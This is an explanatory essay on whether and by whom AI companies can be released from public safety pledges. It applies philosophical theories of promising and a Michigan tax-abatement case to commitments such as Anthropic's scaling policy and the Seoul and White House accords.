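# Who can release a company from a public AI safety promise

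## The promises AI companies make and what release means

Companies that build advanced AI systems have made public promises about safety to presidents, at international summits and in policies on their websites. The promises cover such things as how a company will test a model before launch, how it will guard the model against theft, and when it will pause work. Companies have since rewritten some of these promises and dropped others. When that happens, critics tend to say the company broke its word, and the company tends to say it updated a policy. Which of them is right depends a good deal on who, if anyone, could release the company from its promise.

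In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the company's own rules, the chief executive and a senior safety officer propose such changes and the board approves them. No government, customer or rival had a vote, and it is hard to say whom Anthropic should have asked if it had wanted permission. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the third version of a "living document". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

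### A promise between two people

The terms used to discuss promises are easiest to learn from a small example. Tom has to work on Friday afternoon, when his father comes out of hospital, so his colleague Maya promises Tom that she will drive his father home. Maya is the promisor, the person who makes the promise. Tom is the promisee, the person to whom she owes the drive. His father is the beneficiary, because the drive is for him, even though Maya made the promise to Tom. Often the promisee and the beneficiary are the same person, as they would be if Maya had promised Tom himself a lift.

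Maya's promise gives Tom what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in one specific matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reprints the passage. David Owens, a more recent philosopher of promising, makes a similar point with the example of a lift home, where the promise gives the passenger the right to require the drive. Because the authority is Tom's, he can give it up. If he rings on Thursday to say that his sister will fetch their father after all, Maya no longer owes him anything. Release is this act by the promisee, which ends the promisor's obligation.

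Suppose instead that Tom never rings, and on Friday a lorry overturns and blocks the only road to the hospital. Maya doesn't arrive, and nobody could fairly blame her. She has an excuse, which is a reason that makes non-performance blameless although nobody has released her. Here neither of them has decided anything; events have got in the way. But Maya still owes Tom something. She should ring him as soon as she can, and help him find another way if there is one. If the road opens at six and the father is still sitting in the lobby, she should probably go and get him. (Moral philosophers often separate an excuse from a justification, which shows that breaking the promise was the right thing to do. For judging a pledge, one word can cover both.)

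If the road is clear but Maya goes to the cinema instead, she commits a breach, because she fails to do what she promised without a release or an excuse. A promisor commits a breach on her own, and it adds to what she owes. Maya owes Tom an apology and perhaps the taxi fare, and if his father is still waiting, she ought to leave the film.

When it is too early to say which of these has happened, we can say that the promisor has withdrawn, meaning that she has chosen to stop being guided by the promise, whether or not she has any right to. Maya withdraws, for example, if she texts Tom on Thursday that she won't be coming. If she told him at the start that she could only do it if her shift finished by three, and now it won't, then her promise was conditional and the condition has failed. If she made no such condition and simply prefers the cinema, her text announces a breach, though a considerate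 one, because Tom has a day to make other plans. The warning reduces the harm, but Tom still hasn't released her from the promise.

T. M. Scanlon, whose theory of promising is among the most discussed, included both consent and excuse in a single principle. Someone who has knowingly given another person a wanted assurance must do the thing "in the absence of special justification" and "unless B consents" to its not being done, where B is the promisee. John Rawls's rule of promising also has an exception for "excusing conditions", which he left largely unspecified. A promisor therefore needs either consent or an excuse, not both. Neither philosopher provides for the promisor to consent on the promisee's behalf.

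That last point is easy to lose sight of when the promisor is an organisation, because its procedures look official. Before the 2026 change, the publication Obsolete asked Anthropic what a commitment was worth if the company could walk it back without public scrutiny. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson rejected the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time" and pointed to "a defined process" for making changes. A defined process is useful because it makes a hasty or self-serving withdrawal less likely and leaves a record. But when the people who run it all belong to the promisor, it resembles Maya talking Friday over carefully with her husband without asking Tom. The process could do more only if it was part of the promise from the beginning, so that the company promised to follow the policy as its board might amend it.

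### Three kinds of public pledge

Public AI pledges come in three kinds, and they differ in who stands where Tom stood.

A brokered pledge is a public commitment that a government obtains from several companies. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a list the Biden White House published in July 2023, companies committed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find flaws. Governments obtained further pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026.

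A safety framework is a company's published policy on what safeguards its models must have at given levels of capability. Anthropic's was the first well-known one, and Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Each company writes and revises its own framework, and revisions can be frequent. Anthropic lists four more versions since the February 2026 rewrite, the latest in force since July.

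Other promises are made to particular people, such as customers or staff. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, Anthropic promises not to bind employees, job candidates or former employees to non-disparagement terms (contract clauses against criticising the company) that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. A few lines away, the same policy contains promises about risk reports, and those promises are made to nobody in particular. It is therefore safer to classify each sentence separately than to classify the whole document.

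The kind of pledge matters because release requires a promisee, and some pledges make the promisee much easier to identify than others. The assurance to staff was made to identifiable individuals. An employee could release the company from its promise to her, but not from its promise to a current or former colleague.

The broker of a pledge is the body that obtained and announced it, in this case the government. A broker may also be the promisee, but obtaining a promise is not enough to make it one. If a neighbour had talked Maya into driving Tom's father, the neighbour could not ring on Thursday and call off the drive. The White House wrote in 2023 that companies have a duty "to do right by the public", which makes the government look more like a go-between acting for somebody else. The other companies that signed complicate the question further, since each may have signed partly because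 its rivals did.

Safety frameworks are the hardest case because a company posts its framework on its website for anyone to read, which leaves it unclear who the promisee is. If the promisee is the public, the public has no obvious way to accept or reject a change. If there is no promisee, the framework may be closer to a resolution the company announced, and nobody can release the company because there is no promise to release it from. The first answer seems to bind a company forever to a policy it wrote when it knew less, and the second makes the word "commit" nearly meaningless.

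### Free to make, free to drop?

The word "voluntary" appears in most of these pledges. The White House used it in the heading of its 2023 list, and Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework. The word is accurate in one sense, because no law required the companies to make these pledges. That remains true even where laws now require some safety measures. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework of some kind, but Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate compliance document, so its own policy remains voluntary.

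A company that was free to make a pledge is not therefore free to drop it. Maya was free to say nothing and leave Tom to sort out his own Friday, but once she promised, she was no longer free in the same way. In general, we need not make promises, but "we must keep them when we do", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it. For Rawls, a promise counts only if it is voluntary. If someone had forced Maya to promise, she would have had a good argument that it never bound her. Since voluntariness helps make a promise binding, it would be odd if it also let the promisor out of it.

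The wording of the pledges mostly fits this reading. In 2023 the companies said they intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Naming an end has little point if each company may leave whenever it likes, though a company could argue that by "intend" it meant only a plan. Anthropic's 2026 policy is a clearer example. The company wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and it distinguished "hard commitments" from public goals on which it would grade itself. It drew these distinctions even though the whole document is voluntary. A company that could drop any commitment at will would have less reason to be careful about making one. Fear of bad headlines would also explain the care, so this is only modest evidence that Anthropic takes "commit" to mean more than "plan".

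People also use "voluntary" to mean that no court will enforce the pledge. That may well be true of a given pledge, but it doesn't settle whether the pledge is morally binding. Tom could hardly sue over the drive either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the September 2026 pledge "morally binding". Whatever one makes of that pledge, a pledge can be morally binding even if no court will enforce it.

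A company is free to stop a precaution it never promised to continue. On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause. In an essay published the same day as the report, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called the company's latest measures "voluntary and unilateral" and wrote that it hoped to formalise them over time. If Anthropic resumes releases next month, that may be unwise, but nobody has to release it from a promise, because pausing is not by itself a promise to stay paused. That would be different if Anthropic had also promised to continue the pause until some condition was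 met. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to take in outside evaluators with employee-like access. This is still a commitment, because the adverbs describe how Anthropic came to make it.

If a company kept the right to change its pledge through an amendment clause, it has a better argument for a change than that the pledge was voluntary. The argument then depends on how much the clause allows, such as whether the company can only correct a threshold that turned out badly or can also delete the pledge's central promise.

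### The questions, in order

Someone judging a withdrawal can take the questions below in order. The fourth covers the company's reasons for withdrawing, which are hard to weigh until it is clear what the company owed and to whom.

1. Was it a promise? The company may only have made a forecast, described its present practice or set itself a goal. In that case it needs no release, though people who planned around the statement may still have a complaint.

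2. To whom did the company make it? The promisee may be neither the people whom the pledge would protect nor the government that announced it. Stephen Darwall, another philosopher of promising, compares a promise to a gift, which the other person must accept or at least not refuse. It helps to ask who was ever in a position to refuse this one.

3. Who can release the company, and have they done so? A vote of the company's own board does not count, and nor does the silence of people who never heard about the change.

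4. If nobody has released the company, does it have another ground for withdrawing? It might have an excuse, an amendment clause, or an escape clause, meaning wording that lets it stop complying if a stated event occurs. The complaint that "competitors are blazing ahead", which Semafor quoted from an Anthropic executive, belongs under this question. It describes the company's situation, and no promisee has agreed to anything.

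5. Who relied on the pledge? Reliance means acting, or declining to act, because one trusted a promise. An engineer may have taken a job on the strength of it, or a legislator may have let a bill rest. Such people can lose by a withdrawal even when the promisee has agreed to it.

6. What notice did the company give? Notice means telling those affected that a pledge will end or change, early and clearly enough for them to adjust. A company with every right to withdraw can still do it badly, by telling people on the day.

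## Deciding whether a company statement is a promise

Maya clearly made a promise when she told Tom that she would drive his father home on Friday. She could instead have stated an intention ("I'm planning to drive past the hospital"), a goal ("I'm trying to get away by three"), a prediction ("Your father will be home by five"), or a recommendation that left open whether she would go herself ("Someone from the office ought to fetch him"). She wouldn't need a release from any of these, even if Tom had planned around it.

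Unlike an intention, a promise is meant to survive a change of mind. Lett (1995), in *Tax Abatements and Promissory Estoppel*, quotes a Michigan judge's definition, in which the promisor says that his conduct will match his present words "irrespective of what his will may be when the time for performance arrives". Lett also quotes the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, under which the speaker's words must justify the other person "in understanding that a commitment has been made". Whether a company has made a promise therefore depends on how a reasonable listener would have understood its words, not on what it says it privately meant.

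### Four things to check

The verb is the easiest clue to check, but it can be misleading. "Commit", "undertake" and "will" usually signal a promise. "Plan" and "intend" signal an intention, "aim" and "work toward" a goal, and "should" a recommendation. In the White House's 2023 list, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies "commit to publish reports" on every significant new model they launch within the list's scope, and anyone can find out whether a report exists. They also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is hard to think what a company would have to do to break that commitment, other than dismiss the team.

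The next thing to check is how definite the promised act is. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That commitment names an act and a deadline. It is much harder to pin down what the frameworks themselves commit each company to, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess twelve of them. A vague promise can still be a promise, but it leaves the promisor a lot of discretion over how to keep it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the September 2026 White House accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That objection concerns how little the companies promised, so they may still have promised something.

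A company statement is also more likely to be a promise if the speaker invited other people to count on it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the idea of the accord was to "give the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That is close to a direct invitation. If Maya had said "I'll try, but ask someone else as well", she would have discouraged Tom from counting on her, and he could hardly complain later that she had let him down.

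Finally, the speaker needs authority to bind the company. A researcher who posts online that her employer will delay a model is usually guessing or passing on news. A document the chief executive signed or a policy the board approved is the company's own statement. Managers and spokespeople fall in between, so it helps to ask whether anyone senior saw the statement beforehand and whether the company corrected it afterwards.

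A plain disclaimer will usually outweigh everything else in these checks, because a listener who has been told not to rely on a statement has little reason to treat it as a promise.

### Four statements classified

Press reports paraphrase the September 2026 accord differently, so classifying it takes some care. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies "should" establish four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. An agency report, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), uses "must" and "mandates" in its own summary. A reader who relied on the agency report alone would think the accord's wording was stricter than it was. But that report also quotes the accord's closing words,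 which change the classification.

| Statement | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The White House, 2023: companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming" (attacking their own models to find flaws) | Promise | The verb is strong, and outsiders can check whether testing took place. The company decides how thorough it is, and only models more powerful than its best one at the time count. |
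| Seoul, 2024: companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | Conditional promise | The act is definite and so is the condition. Each company sets thresholds for itself, so a company with lax ones has promised less. |
| White House accord, 2026: companies "should" implement four layers of controls and audits | Recommendation if read alone, promise if read with the ending | "Should" only says what companies ought to do. But the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". |
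| Anthropic's roadmap, 2026: "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets | Goals | The company told readers in advance that these were not hard commitments. It did say that it would grade its progress in public, and that part is a promise. |

The Seoul statement is the clearest of the four, and people at the time took it as a promise. The UK government, which announced the pledge with South Korea, said the companies had "committed to not develop or deploy" models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed "companies' commitments to halt their models". The Seoul text says that the companies' approaches may evolve, which bears on when they may change course, but the pledge is still a commitment rather than a hope.

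The White House called the 2023 list "only a first step" towards "binding obligations". The more natural reading is that legal obligations would follow, rather than that the list was not meant to bind anyone. The 2026 signatories addressed this more directly, writing that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law, but that they were committed to them either way.

A disclaimer can keep even a specific goal from being a promise, as it does in Anthropic's roadmap. One goal there is to publish a policy roadmap with concrete proposals for rules that grow stricter as risks increase. This is specific enough to promise, and it would have been a promise if the company had written "we commit to publish". As written, if Anthropic doesn't publish the proposals, it will have missed a goal but not broken a promise.

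### General Motors and the township of Ypsilanti

A sentence that sounds reassuring but contains no promise is harder to recognise, and two Michigan courts disagreed about one in 1993. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' decision, *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), General Motors (GM) had two plants in Ypsilanti, and the township granted it eleven tax reductions over the years. GM applied for one of these in October 1988, asking for half off the personal property tax for twelve years on a $75 million project to build a new Chevrolet Caprice at its Willow Run plant.

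At the public hearing, plant manager Harvey Williams read a prepared statement saying that the finished project, with "favorable market demand", would "allow Willow Run to continue production and maintain continuous employment". The township board unanimously approved the reduction. In December 1991, GM announced that it would move the work from Willow Run, which employed more than 4,000 people, to Arlington, Texas. It cited record losses and said that Caprice sales had fallen below 100,000 a year, compared with the 330,000 it had projected.

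The township sued, and in February 1993 the trial judge ordered GM not to move production. He found no contract, but he enforced GM's promise through promissory estoppel, the doctrine that can enforce a promise without a contract when someone has reasonably relied on it. He interpreted Williams's sentence in light of years of similar applications, in which GM had told the township each time what the investment would do for jobs. According to Lett, the judge also gave heavy weight to the fact that GM had decided to invest in Willow Run before it asked for the tax relief, so the township didn't need to offer tax relief to get the investment. The judge could see only one logical reason for the township to give up half the tax, which was that GM had said it would build the cars there for as long as it built them at all.

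GM argued that "favorable market demand" meant enough demand to keep both its Willow Run and Arlington plants busy on two shifts. The judge rejected this because nobody had mentioned Arlington to the township. He calculated that the township had given up over $2 million in local taxes between 1988 and 1992, and wrote that GM had "lulled the people of the Ypsilanti area into giving up millions".

The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the decision on August 3, 1993. Promissory estoppel, it held, needs an "actual, clear, and definite promise", and GM had made none. Companies that ask for tax relief naturally talk about jobs, because creating jobs is the purpose of the relief. The statute also required applicants to certify that their project was reasonably likely to create or keep employment. As for Williams, he had expressed a qualified expectation, in the sort of "hyperbole and puffery" a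 company uses when it wants a concession. (Puffery is sales talk that no sensible listener takes literally.)

The court also held that even if there had been a promise, relying on it would not have been reasonable. It pointed to the hearing, where the chairman of the county commissioners complained that the plant had given no commitments and "might move tomorrow". A worker with eighteen years at the company said he would like it to stay until he could retire, "but they are not promising anything". Nobody on the board contradicted them, and the board's resolution didn't make the tax relief conditional on keeping the plant open. The state's supreme court declined to hear the case, and GM closed the plant.

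Lett argues that the trial judge was right, and his reading of the history is somewhat persuasive, since GM knew why the township kept saying yes. But the appeal court seems to have the stronger argument on the narrower question of what Williams said. "It will allow us to continue" describes what a project makes possible, and a company can say that truthfully without promising to continue.

Another Michigan case from the same year shows that a direct question about future conduct, and an answer to it, would have made a difference. The Currys, who were dairy farmers, asked their bank whether it would keep supporting them if they stayed in business. The officers told them there was no reason to worry, because the bank would support them. The Currys then didn't make a serious bid in a government scheme that paid farmers to leave dairying, and the bank later refused them a new loan. The Michigan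 Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the bank had made a promise.

Much corporate language about AI safety resembles Williams's sentence more than the bank's answer. If a company writes that a new safety team "will allow us to stay ahead of emerging risks" and then closes the team, critics may fairly call the decision reckless or the original sentence misleading, but they would have trouble showing that the company broke a promise. The reversal also suggests that anyone who wants a commitment should ask for one at the time, in plain words, and write down the answer. The court's point about the statute may matter more as laws begin to require safety frameworks, because a statement that every company has to file is weaker evidence of what a particular company chose to promise.

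The reversal doesn't help a company that used much clearer words. The Seoul signatories said what they would not do, rather than that their thresholds would "allow" them to act responsibly. A court's demand for clarity also doesn't settle the moral question, since a judge about to order a car plant to stay open has reason to ask for more certainty than a disappointed neighbour does.

### If the pledge was only marketing

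A cynic may object that company pledges are advertising and shouldn't be read as promises, since companies sign them to look responsible and everyone knows it.

Motive doesn't decide whether someone has promised, even though companies probably do sign safety pledges at least partly for publicity. A man who borrows £50 with no intention of repaying it has still promised to repay it, and his insincerity makes things worse for him. The same goes for a company that signed a pledge for publicity.

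A company that calls its pledge puffery is saying that sensible people would not have believed it. Yet the companies wanted people to believe these pledges, and said so. The accord refers to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Basu quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the signing: "Safety is how trust is earned." A company that hopes its pledge will win customers or head off regulation because people trust it will struggle to argue later that they were naive to do so.

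This argument has a limit, as the GM case shows. GM stood to save half its tax bill on the project, and the appeal court still found no promise. Profit can't turn a hopeful statement into a commitment. It matters when the words were already clear and the company's only remaining defence is that nobody should have taken them at face value. That defence may be reasonable for a particular pledge if the company can show that its audience discounted the pledge when it was made, as people at the Ypsilanti hearing did.

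### Companies as promisors, and new management

Someone might still doubt that a company can promise anything, because it has no mind of its own. On this view, only the people who run the company can make promises, and they eventually leave.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reply to this kind of doubt in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it is organised to form judgements and goals and act on them fairly consistently. Its judgements need not match those of its members. For example, a board of three might agree to launch a model if and only if the safeguards are strong and the tests are reliable. Ana believes both, Ben believes only that the safeguards are strong, and Chloe believes only that the tests are reliable. If they vote on the launch itself, it loses two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass two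 to one and the board's rule commits it to launching, so the company would hold a position that most of its directors reject.

A company can hold a commitment that is more than the sum of what its managers currently want. To judge a withdrawal, it is enough that the company can state what it will do, keep a record of having said so, and direct its staff accordingly. This leaves open whether a company can feel bound or guilty, which some will think real promising requires. Companies already rely on these abilities whenever they borrow money or sign a lease. They have the same abilities when the subject is safety, though it would be convenient for them to deny it.

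If the company is the promisor, a new chief executive inherits the promise along with the company's debts. She is responsible for what the company does about the promise now, though she isn't to blame for making it. The accord's wording fits this view, since the people who signed it wrote that "each of our companies" was committed. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI as its president, and OpenAI would still have signed if he left.

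At trial, GM made the related argument that nobody below the chief executive could have bound the company. According to Lett, the judge answered that headquarters had reviewed the plant manager's statement and that lower-ranking GM officials had made binding commitments in other states. The appeal court found no promise and did not discuss who could have made one.

Some promises bind only the person who makes them. If a chief executive says "I will resign before we launch a model I think is unsafe", only he can keep that promise, and his successor hasn't made it. But if he pledges what the company will do, and has the authority to do so, his successor can't drop the pledge just because she would never have agreed to it. She can ask for the company to be released, or look for grounds in the pledge's own terms for withdrawing it.

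## What theories of promising say about who may release

If Maya promises Tom that she will drive his father home, nearly all philosophers of promising would say that Tom is the one who can release her. They disagree about why, which makes little practical difference when only two people are involved. It starts to matter when a company addresses a promise to everyone who visits its website, such as "We will not release a new model until outside experts have tested it." Whether anyone can release the company from that promise, as Tom can release Maya, depends partly on what gives Tom that power.

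### Four accounts of why promises bind

On one account, Maya put herself under an obligation simply by telling Tom that she was doing so. Philosophers call this a normative power, an ability to change what people owe each other by expressing the will to change it. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, points out that consent works in much the same way. A tenant who tells a plumber to come in makes it permissible for him to enter just by saying so.

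Supporters of this account differ over why people should have such a power. Joseph Raz, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it gives people more control over their lives by letting them commit themselves to others. Shiffrin thinks people need it to have close relationships on equal terms. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, thinks people often want authority over what someone else will do, and want it for its own sake. He imagines a man who hasn't decided whether to join an anti-war march but predicts that he will, and tells the organiser to keep him a seat on the coach. If he changes his mind, he ought to warn her so that she can fill the seat. If he had promised to march, a warning wouldn't be enough, even though a good prediction would have been just as useful to her in planning the coach. Owens concludes that the promise must give her something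 other than information, namely the right to decide whether he marches.

If that is how promises work, the power to release belongs to whoever received the authority. A company could give that authority to every reader of its website. Owens's reason for wanting authority also seems to apply well to the public, since people who fear a dangerous model want a say in whether it is launched as well as an accurate forecast of the date. The other two reasons are harder to extend to the public. Shiffrin builds her account around people who are close to each other, and Raz says the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. A company could also object that it never meant to give millions of strangers a right to decide anything. Owens would take that objection seriously, because he holds that nobody can promise by accident. But a company that chose the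 word "commit" would have some trouble showing that it meant something else.

David Hume found it mysterious that an act of will could create an obligation, and compared the idea to transubstantiation. He thought promises make sense only among people who already have a custom of making and keeping them. In his account, people first keep their word because they benefit from being trusted, and later come to feel that they ought to. John Rawls also treated promising as a social practice, but he based the duty to keep promises on fairness. He argued that anyone who accepts the benefits of a just practice must do their part under its rules, so someone who wins trust by promising and then breaks the promise is a free rider.

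The usual rules of promising let the promisee release the promisor. But if breaking a promise is wrong because it exploits the practice of promising, then the promisor seems to have cheated everyone who takes part in it. Van Roojen explains in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that all of them would then be equally entitled to complain and to forgive. That might support the view that a company owes its safety pledge to everybody, but it would also allow a stranger to forgive Maya for leaving Tom's father in the lobby. In *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, de Kenessey offers convention theorists a reply by comparing promising to chess, where a player who cheats wrongs her opponent and not everyone else who plays the game.

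The convention theorist would still have to say who takes part in the practice when a company publishes a pledge. The customs for promises between friends are old and fairly clear, but those for corporate safety pledges are only a few years old, and companies and their critics disagree about whether a company may change a pledge by announcing a new version. Thinking harder about promises in general won't settle that disagreement. A follower of Rawls would have to find out which rules the participants accept, and then ask whether those rules are fair to the people who depend on them.

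T. M. Scanlon explains the duty without relying on a custom. Liberman (2020) describes his example of two strangers from different societies, standing on opposite banks of a river, whose hunting weapons have landed on each other's side. They manage to promise an exchange, although they share no practice of promising. What matters for Scanlon is that one person deliberately gave another an assurance that the other wanted. He sets out the conditions in what he calls Principle F, which van Roojen and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both quote in full. In Maya's case they are:

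1. Maya voluntarily and intentionally leads Tom to expect that she will drive his father home, unless Tom agrees to her not doing so.
2. She knows that Tom wants to be sure of this.
3. She speaks in order to give him that assurance, and has good reason to believe that she has given it.
4. Tom knows that she has these intentions and beliefs.
5. Maya intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
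6. Tom knows that she has this knowledge and this intention.

If all six hold, Maya must drive unless she has a special justification or Tom consents to her not driving. Tom's consent also appears in the first condition, so his power to release her is part of what she led him to expect from the start. The last three conditions make sure that Maya's intentions are in the open. They would fail if she had left a map of the hospital on her desk, hoping that Tom would see it and stop worrying, and he did not know she had put it there for him.

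A company that publishes a pledge to reassure people it knows are worried can probably meet the first three conditions for much of the public. The others are harder to meet because they concern what each person knows. A customer who read the pledge and understood why the company wrote it could qualify, but someone who has never heard of the company could not. Under Principle F, a public pledge therefore has many promisees, though far fewer than everyone, and each can consent only on their own behalf. The company may owe other people something less. According to course notes from Pomona College (2023), Scanlon's further principles about raising expectations allow a speaker to correct a listener's mistake instead of doing what the listener expects.

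Principle F also seems to leave out people who heard the pledge and didn't believe it. Scanlon considers a man who has broken so many promises that the friend lending him money doesn't expect to be repaid. Scanlon admits that it sounds wrong to say the man needn't repay, and suggests that he owes the money out of gratitude. Shiffrin replies that he owes it because he promised. In her version, the lender says the money is not a gift but still doubts that the man will repay it. Her objection is especially important for company pledges, because if only believers had a claim, a company could reduce what it owed by becoming known for breaking its word.

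Critics have also accused Scanlon of circular reasoning. Tom expects the drive because Maya has an obligation, but she has the obligation only if he expects the drive. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace would avoid the circularity by appealing to a social practice that creates the expectation. Van Roojen thinks this is unnecessary, because the conditions can all become true at once and Tom can still have good reason for his belief. On both views, Tom is the one whose consent releases Maya.

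On Margaret Gilbert's account, Maya and Tom made a commitment together. Each openly showed a readiness to be committed with the other, and both knew it. They jointly endorsed the plan that Maya would drive. Because the plan belongs to both of them, it is easy to see why Maya can't cancel it alone, but less obvious why Tom can.

De Kenessey, who holds a similar view, answers this by treating a promise as a proposal for a joint decision about what one of two people will do. Some proposals, such as an offer of a lift, take effect only if the other person says yes, but a promise takes effect unless the other person objects. Ending a promise is also a joint decision, but here the default depends on who suggests it. In his example, he has promised his partner, Dee Dee, to wash the dishes. If she tells him not to worry about them, he is free of the promise without having to say anything. If he says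 he's tired and asks to leave them until tomorrow, he is free only if she agrees. The defaults differ because he bears most of the burden of keeping the promise, so he is likely to be too eager to drop it.

Readers who understand a company's pledge and don't object have therefore done enough to make it binding. If they later hear that the company is dropping the pledge and say nothing, their silence doesn't release it. A public consultation also wouldn't release the company from what it owes to people who didn't respond.

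A company could reply that its policy was only ever a loose plan. De Kenessey allows that some joint decisions are easy to undo. If he and Dee Dee have merely agreed to go for a walk, he can cancel by saying "Sorry, I can't go walking after all", unless she objects. If she has made him promise, he needs her permission. Whether a company's policy is more like the agreement or the promise depends on its wording. Gilbert's own account makes it harder for the public to be a promisee at all, because she requires each party to express a readiness to take part, and most people have never expressed anything to an AI company about its safety policy.

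### The son, his mother and everyone who benefits

Hart (1955), in *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?*, the French translation of his essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?", discusses a man who promises a friend, in return for a favour, to look after the friend's aged mother while the friend is away. If the man breaks the promise, the mother may be physically harmed, but Hart holds that he has wronged the friend, because the right to the care belongs to the friend. The friend can insist on the care or give up his right to it, but his mother can't release the man from the promise.

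Hart identifies who holds the right by looking back at the transaction that created the duty. Looking at what will happen if nobody performs the duty shows only who benefits from it. He pictures the promisor at one end of a chain and the right-holder at the other, free to use it as he chooses. An unsafe AI model might harm almost anyone, so almost anyone benefits from a promise to test it, but that doesn't establish who holds the right.

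On a will theory of rights, to have a right is to control another person's duty. According to Sreenivasan's *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (2005), full control, as Hart described it, consists of the powers to waive the duty, to enforce it after a breach, and to waive the compensation that the breach makes due.

Interest theorists disagree. They think a right protects some interest of the person who has it, whether or not that person has any control over it, so they can say that the mother has a claim to the care. They also have good objections to will theories. A woman in a coma still has a right not to be robbed, although she can't waive it. And the right not to be enslaved seems stronger because nobody can sign it away. Safety pledges raise both problems, since they may protect small children, and we might not want a badly informed or desperate person to be able to give up the protection.

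Interest theorists have difficulty saying where the claims stop. Sreenivasan imagines that you promise your brother to pay your sister £100. If she has a claim because she will gain, perhaps her child does too, because she will spend the money on the child. A grandmother who likes to see her grandchildren do well might also have one. One remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extensional Adequacy of Theories of Rights*, is to count only people the duty is meant to benefit. That would exclude the grandmother, but almost everyone would still have a claim under a pledge to prevent a catastrophe.

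Under Raz's stricter test, which Molina quotes, a person has a right only if one of their interests is by itself a sufficient reason to hold someone else to a duty. Your sister's child probably fails this test, because wanting a present is not enough to oblige you to pay her mother. But an interest in not dying in a disaster that a company could have prevented might well be enough. If so, the company would owe everyone reasonable care even if it had promised nothing, and releasing it from the pledge would not remove that duty.

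Even if the mother does have a claim of her own, she would not gain the son's power of release. The man would still owe the care to the son, who may have his own reasons for wanting it. It is also doubtful whether a claim that she got only from the promise would survive if the son called the arrangement off. In Sreenivasan's example, once your brother waives the payment, your sister's loss no longer shows that you have broken your duty. (Courts let some beneficiaries enforce a contract, but enforcing a duty is different from waiving it.)

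A beneficiary who relied on a promise can have a better argument for having rights. In course notes from Pomona College, a student asks about someone who turned down other carers because he expected the promised care. The lecturer accepts that he may well have rights, but says they come from his expectation and not from the fact that he stood to benefit. This would matter to a firm that built its business around a company's safety pledge, even if the company had made the pledge to someone else.

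### A promise to three neighbours

A public pledge may have hundreds or millions of promisees, and the effect of one person's consent depends on how the promisees hold the promise. In a smaller case, Maya promises her neighbours Asha, Bill and Carmen that she will stop playing the drums at ten.

If she had promised each of them separately, she would owe the same thing three times over. If Bill tells her to play as late as she likes, he has released her from her promise to him and can't complain if she plays at midnight, but Asha and Carmen still can. Sreenivasan gives the example of a man who owes it to both his fiancée and his mother to reach the church on time. If his mother releases him, he still owes it to his fiancée.

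Alternatively, the three neighbours might have asked Maya for quiet as a group and received a single promise. Bill then has no separate promise to release her from. When he tells her to carry on, he is giving his opinion as one member of the group, and she still owes the group quiet until the group decides otherwise. If she plays at midnight, she breaks her promise to all three, although it would be unreasonable for Bill to complain after telling her to carry on.

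In either case Maya has to stop drumming at ten, because she can't be quiet for Asha and loud for Bill. But if she had promised to clear the snow from their front paths, she could skip Bill's. A company's promise to delete customers' data is like the promise to clear snow, because each customer can release the company separately. Most safety pledges are more like the promise about the drums, because the company either releases the untested model or it doesn't. Even if a thousand people consent, it has to wait as long as one other person has a claim.

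If a promise is made to a group jointly, the group might be able to decide on behalf of its members whether to release the company. If the members have never agreed how to make that decision, unanimity is the safest assumption, because it means that nobody loses a claim without consenting. Three neighbours can easily reach unanimity, but with a million promisees release is almost impossible, because a single person who never opens the company's email could hold it to the pledge indefinitely.

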